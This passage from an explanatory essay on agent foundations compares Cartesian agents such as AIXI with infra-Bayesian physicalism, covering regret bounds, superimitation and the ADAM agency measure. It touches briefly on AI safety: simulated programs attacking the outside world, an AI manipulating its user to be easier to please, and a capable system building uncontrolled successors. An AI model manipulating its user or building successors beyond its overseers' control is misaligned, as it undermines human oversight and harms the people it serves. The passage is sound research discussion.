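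It is also debatable which model is simpler. A Cartesian theory needs less mathematics, since it doesn't use computational universes or the bridge transform. But a physicalist hypothesis can describe the same world in far fewer bits, because it needs no bridge rule. Easier mathematics matters more when choosing where to start, but it isn't evidence that the Cartesian model is close to the truth.

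### Problems that an outside agent would also have

Traps would defeat an agent outside the world as surely as one inside it, and even an outside agent may face an environment too complex for its hypotheses to describe.

Limited computation is an equally clear case. Finding the best policy for a general Markov decision process takes longer the more states there are. A room with 300 objects, each in one of two states, has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) states, so no computer could list them all. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" prior that would avoid this problem. The prior should favour short descriptions and be rich enough to model the real world. Finding a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis should also be feasible, as should learning which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound if there are no traps.

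One approach is to describe large environments as combinations of small ones. In a language Kosoy has studied, a hypothesis can combine processes that run side by side without interacting, or nest fast processes inside slow ones. The time needed to find the best policy is then polynomial in the length of the description. If the 300 objects change independently, the description has 300 small parts instead of 2³⁰⁰ states. This approach does not depend on where the agent is, and Kosoy suggests that a physicalist theory may later need a prior with analogous properties.

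Some work on traps also doesn't depend on where the agent is located. In an approach called the expanding safety envelope, the agent starts with some actions that it knows are safe and uses them to discover others. A robot on a frozen lake, for example, might test the ice ahead with a pole before stepping on it. The theorist then compares the agent with the best policy it could have discovered this way, not with one that requires knowing from the start where the ice is thin.

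The Cartesian setting also lets theorists study traps while giving the agent unlimited computing power, or study limited computation in environments without traps. But for a physicalist agent, a computation may be harmful in itself, for instance if it simulates a person in agony. Thinking for longer can then be an irreversible mistake, so theorists cannot study the drawbacks of thinking separately from traps.

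Separation can also hide what people most want to know, such as how an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but they regard its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it leaves this question unclear.

### An ideal agent and its theorems

Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AIXI, nonetheless calls it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory" (2015). Physics students learn how a perfect sphere rolls before they study real objects. AIXI is similarly unrealistic but necessary for understanding more complicated cases.

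An exact definition also helps to settle arguments. Christiano argued that AIXI would despair. It would learn physics, notice that its computer already explains everything its body does, and conclude that its own choices have no effect. It would then consider only wild scenarios in which they mattered. Wyeth replies in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that this misreads the formula. AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input, so the simplest explanation for its arm's movements is that they follow its actions. Explaining them through the computer would take extra bits. Even if AIXI gave some probability to having no influence, that possibility would add the same amount to the value of every action and so cancel out.

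Orseau and Ring's theory assumes less structure. Wyeth and Hutter grant that its most extreme version, in which the agent is just a string of bits inside the environment, seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

One objection is that theorems may be plentiful in the Cartesian setting because it leaves out the hard part. Kosoy answers a similar objection to expected utility by pointing to the control theory, game theory and learning theory that people have built on it. A theory's richness, connections with other knowledge and usefulness are each evidence that it is on the right track. This standard is reasonable, but it supports the Cartesian boundary less well than it supports expected utility, because many of the Cartesian framework's successes are in games, where the boundary is nearly real.

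### What carries over

The best evidence that results carry over comes from a theorem that doesn't involve agents. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether Solomonoff induction can learn the predictable parts of a sequence when the rest is unpredictable. They had in mind supervised learning, where a computer learns to label examples and the labels may follow a simple rule even if the examples don't.

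Wyeth and Hutter applied these results almost unchanged to joint AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They treated the actions as the unpredictable part of the sequence and the observations as the predictable part, which gave them both their negative and their positive results about what joint AIXI can learn. Extending the 2011 theorem to sequences that involve chance is an open problem for both lines of research. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes this extension, and the work on joint AIXI requires it.

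Infra-Bayesian physicalism reuses a good deal of the Cartesian theory too, though often in a changed role:

| | Cartesian theory | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | What hypotheses are about | Outputs and inputs of the agent's program |
| History | What has happened to the agent | An input on which the world may run the program |
| Policy | A free choice of actions | A possible pattern of outputs from the program |
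| Sets of probabilities | Useful when the truth is too complex to model | Also needed to find the agent in the world |
| Selfish loss function | Specified directly | Converted from a Cartesian one |
| Ideal agent | AIXI | None known |
| Regret bounds | Many, mostly without traps | None as of 2025 |

The definitions in the table carry over better than the theorems. Even within the Cartesian setting, a proof about AIXI does not automatically apply to a computable approximation of it, as a reader of *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* pointed out, so each approximation needs further theorems.

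Some conclusions about Cartesian agents may even reverse for physicalist ones. Suppose simulators in another universe want to influence Alice, who is powerful, but not her colleague Bob. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice has much more reason than Bob to think she is in a simulation, even if their priors look the same. But a simulation that fools Alice has to include a convincing Bob, since she sees him every day. If Bob is a physicalist agent, he expects to experience any world that runs his program, so he gives this simulation as much weight as she does. This is Kosoy's argument for the conjecture that physicalist agents with similar priors and evidence will reach similar conclusions.

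### Is there still a boundary?

The fixed inputs and outputs of a physicalist agent's program look rather like a Cartesian boundary. The theory also assumes that the agent's own computer, if it has one, returns correct answers. Ogren adds that formal guarantees will need further assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory.

Suppose a robot saw a red lamp, pulled a lever and then saw a green lamp, and heat damage later changes "red" to "green" in its memory. By Kosoy and Appel's definition, the altered history is not real, because the world never ran the robot's program on a history in which the first lamp was green. The robot's policy therefore no longer determines what it does, and when it plans, it has to assume the worst about its behaviour after such an accident.

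This does amount to a boundary, but a less harmful one than AIXI's. AIXI has no hypothesis in which heat changes its memory, so it can't plan to avoid the heat. A physicalist agent can have such a hypothesis and take precautions, but it has no guarantee about how well it will do after the precautions fail. The boundary has moved from the agent's beliefs to the conditions of the theorems people hope to prove about the agent.

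### A learning theory for physicalist agents

In 2025 Ogren called the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Nobody had proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent, or even settled on a definition of regret under which such an agent could learn. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds from the same year apply to agents with ordinary actions and observations.

Kosoy has sketched a candidate definition in which the agent, like metacognitive agents, learns about mathematics by running programs and uses what it learns to plan. Running programs is safer than experimenting in a world with traps.

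The agent in this sketch has three parts. The Simulator is a computer that runs whatever programs it receives, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses those programs and studies the results. After τ steps of training, it writes a program for the Controller, which then interacts with the outside world. During training, the agent receives no observations from outside. A robot that has to cross a frozen lake, for example, would compare thousands of simulated crossings before moving.

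Simplified a little, the condition for successful learning is that, for training times τ from 0 to N − 1,

average of L(τ) ≤ average of [L\*(τ) + e(τ) · ε].

L(τ) is the agent's expected loss after τ steps of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. L\*(τ) is the lowest expected loss any policy for the Learner could achieve with the same amount of training. ε depends on the mathematical hypothesis and on N, and must shrink to zero as N grows. So far this is an ordinary regret bound, except that it compares different amounts of computing instead of successive steps in the world.

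The new factor e(τ) is the highest probability, under the hypothesis, that the world contains a copy of the agent that has followed its rule up to that stage. If the agent has only one chance in 1,000 of existing, its choices can't change the expected loss by more than 0.001, so any behaviour would satisfy an ordinary bound of 0.01. Multiplying the bound by e(τ) reduces it to 0.00001, so the agent has to do well in the cases where it exists.

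The Learner must also be able to choose its simulations at random. If it always ran the same ten simulations, the worst-case rule would have to allow for a mathematics in which those ten are misleading. But randomness helps only if the agent can ignore very unlikely events. In a world with enough copies of the agent, such an event will happen to one of them. Kosoy therefore gives the agent credit if its randomised policy is close to another policy with a low loss.

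A regret bound of the Cartesian form can therefore be stated for physicalist agents, though nobody has shown that any such agent can meet it. The sketch also restores some of the Cartesian boundary, because it ignores every side effect of the Simulator and requires the Learner to trust the Simulator's reports and the Controller to run its program correctly.

Kosoy defends this by arguing that a fair test judges an agent by its decisions, not by how it reaches them. Programs in the Simulator also seem unlikely to learn how to attack the outside world, because they receive no information from it. This gives some reassurance about attacks but doesn't address the worry about simulated people in agony, who would suffer even if nothing escaped.

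### Superimitation and the measure of agency

Kosoy recommends starting with the Cartesian case most explicitly for superimitation, a problem that arises in her plan for aligning AI with human values. One agent, the imitator, receives the complete policy of another, the original, and has to pursue the same goals much more effectively. Suppose the original is a chess player who tries to win but can't see more than three moves ahead. An ordinary imitator would copy the player's blunders, while a superimitator would infer that the player wants to win and play better chess. Existing methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually aim only to match the original, or to do better by removing random errors.

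The full plan relies on physicalism. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the agents in it, decide which one is its user and work out what the user wants. It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility for the user.

A Cartesian AI would struggle to find the user, because someone would have to specify where the user's inputs and outputs are. The user's observations might begin at the retina or at the surface of the brain. If the AI receives signals from sensors on the user's muscles, it may conclude that the sensors are what matters. A physicalist AI already has beliefs about which programs the world runs, so it only needs a way to test which of them are agents. To identify the user, Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with that person, so that each can see what the other does. No other agent would interact with the AI so directly. The AI would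 consider only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would have no reason to make them easier to please.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* nevertheless advises researchers to begin with Cartesian agents, because inferring goals from a policy is hard even when nobody has to find the agent first. Its proposed tool is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which scores how much a policy π resembles the deliberate pursuit of a goal. In outline, the score is

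g(π) = max over U and M of [C(π, U, M) − K(U, M)].

U is a possible utility function, and M is a universal machine that determines a possible Solomonoff prior for the agent. C(π, U, M) is the length of the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π, judged by U and that prior. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe U and M together.

Suppose the chess player's policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, and no policy shorter than 4,000 bits wins as often. If "win at chess" and a suitable prior take 800 bits to describe, this interpretation scores 4,000 − 800 = 3,200. Another interpretation is that the player's goal is to make exactly these moves, including the blunders. No shorter policy achieves that goal as well, so C is 5,000. But describing the goal also takes about 5,000 bits, so the score is about zero.

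Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals, since every policy is perfect for the goal of following that policy. Subtracting K answers this well-known objection, because such goals then add nothing to a policy's ADAM score. The score can also be read as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its description, and AIXI's score is infinite. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, ADAM changes by at most a constant under a different choice of universal machine for measuring complexity.

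To infer an agent's goal, one looks for the utility functions that achieve the maximum or come close to it. For a rock, which is hardly an agent, no goal will stand out. Kosoy conjectured that for a perfect agent, all the candidates would be essentially equivalent. The conjecture is false as stated, though a modified version may be true.

Even in a true version, the inference would become exact only as the original agent approached perfection, when there is nothing left to improve. For a weaker agent, errors in the inferred goal may cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Suppose the original earns 80 of a possible 100 points, measured by its real goal. An imitator that perfectly pursues a slightly wrong version of that goal might earn only 75. The imitator therefore needs an advantage that outweighs its errors. Kosoy's preferred solution is a faster computer, which would let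 the imitator run simulations that the original had no time for.

The dilemma does not depend on where the agent is, and physicalism would not remove it, which is a good reason to start with the Cartesian case. One could also plausibly carry the measure over to the physicalist case, since Kosoy and Appel's physicalist measure of intelligence has the same general form. Their measure assumes that the agent's goal and prior are known, but Kosoy thinks one could remove that assumption the way ADAM does. Nobody has yet worked out the physicalist version in detail.

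### Are people Cartesian agents?

The plan has to model the user as some kind of agent, and it is unclear which kind. Kosoy considers three possibilities.

People may be physicalist agents, in which case the AI and the measure of agency should be physicalist too. The main obstacle to this view used to be the monotonicity principle, which people plainly don't obey. Ogren's revision removes that principle from the theory, so the view now looks more plausible than it did in 2021.

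Alternatively, people may be Cartesian agents, and the AI could treat the user's viewpoint, rather than its own, as special. Kosoy calls such an AI transcartesian. Each of its hypotheses would include a bridge rule that extracts the user's actions and observations from the physical state of the world, and the user's own program would have to produce those actions. The AI's goal could then depend directly on the user's experiences. But the bridge rule might lead the AI to believe that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy replies that a Cartesian user would find the same hypothesis convincing, so the two would agree. Their agreement would prevent a conflict between them, but it would not protect them from a simulator who deceives them both.

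Alternatively, people may be Cartesian and the AI physicalist, and someone would use Kosoy and Appel's recipe to convert the user's goals. The monotonicity principle in the 2021 theory would have distorted those goals, but the revision weakens that objection as well.

Kosoy doubts that philosophical argument alone can settle whether people are Cartesian, and would rather develop the theory and compare it with cognitive science. This uncertainty is another reason to study Cartesian agents. If people are Cartesian, the theory is more than a preliminary step, because the AI will need it to understand its user.

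### Can the foundations be repaired later?

Critics of working out the Cartesian case first think that its assumptions may be too deep to remove later. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a character who speaks for both Bensinger and Yudkowsky argues that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. An AI that starts out Cartesian can't properly represent changes to its own reasoning. Before it can improve itself much, it or its programmers have to remove the Cartesian assumption, which is the kind of change it is worst at understanding.

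This is a strong argument against building a Cartesian AI and relying on it to correct itself, but a much weaker one against studying such an AI on paper, as Yudkowsky's comparison with the rolling sphere suggests, because theorists can account for anvils even if AIXI can't. Bensinger's other worry does apply to theorists. He fears that elegant Cartesian models will distract the people best suited to work on foundations, and that by the time anyone understands how to patch such a model, they could have built a naturalized one from scratch.

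Demski and Garrabrant argue that today's basic concepts of agency are probably wrong, because they don't transfer well to embedded agents. Optimisation, for example, usually means taking a function from actions to rewards and picking the action with the highest reward. An embedded agent has no such function, since it takes only one action and that action is just another fact about the world.

They use another version of the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill to show how badly the old idea can fail. A program knows its own source code and searches for a proof of what it would receive for each choice. If it finds a proof that the five is worth more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it could prove the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". It would then take the five, which would make the second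 half true in the logician's sense, because an "if" sentence with a false condition always counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem that is enough to make it provable. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the five, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

This example supports the critics, because an ordinary optimiser fails at a trivial choice once it is put inside its world. The later history supports them less. A physicalist agent needs sets of probabilities to compare its options, so one of the basic concepts did have to change, but the theory of such sets, infra-Bayesianism, came from work on the Cartesian case.

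Wyeth is more optimistic still, and suspects that some "embarrassingly small modification" of AIXI will solve or at least patch the problems of embeddedness. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth points out, like Hutter, that people got by as dualists, and adds that standard language model training does nothing in particular about embeddedness. The comparison with people is not very convincing. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul still knows that alcohol impairs judgement and that a blow to the head can cause confusion, but AIXI cannot represent such effects on itself directly. Wyeth half concedes this by suggesting that conscious beliefs may be the wrong place to look. Wyeth originally promised rebuttals to nearly every criticism of AIXI in the post, but now calls that a drastic overstatement and accepts that many of the criticisms are roughly correct, though not formal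 enough.

Wyeth's better argument is that the failures are worth studying in detail. Researchers in computational complexity routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they meet, and researchers could do the same here. If a Cartesian agent provably could not improve itself beyond some point, that would suggest a way to build useful systems with limited power by avoiding the kinds of training that produce embedded agents. Wyeth warns against taking too much comfort from this, since a sufficiently capable Cartesian system might still automate building non-Cartesian successors.
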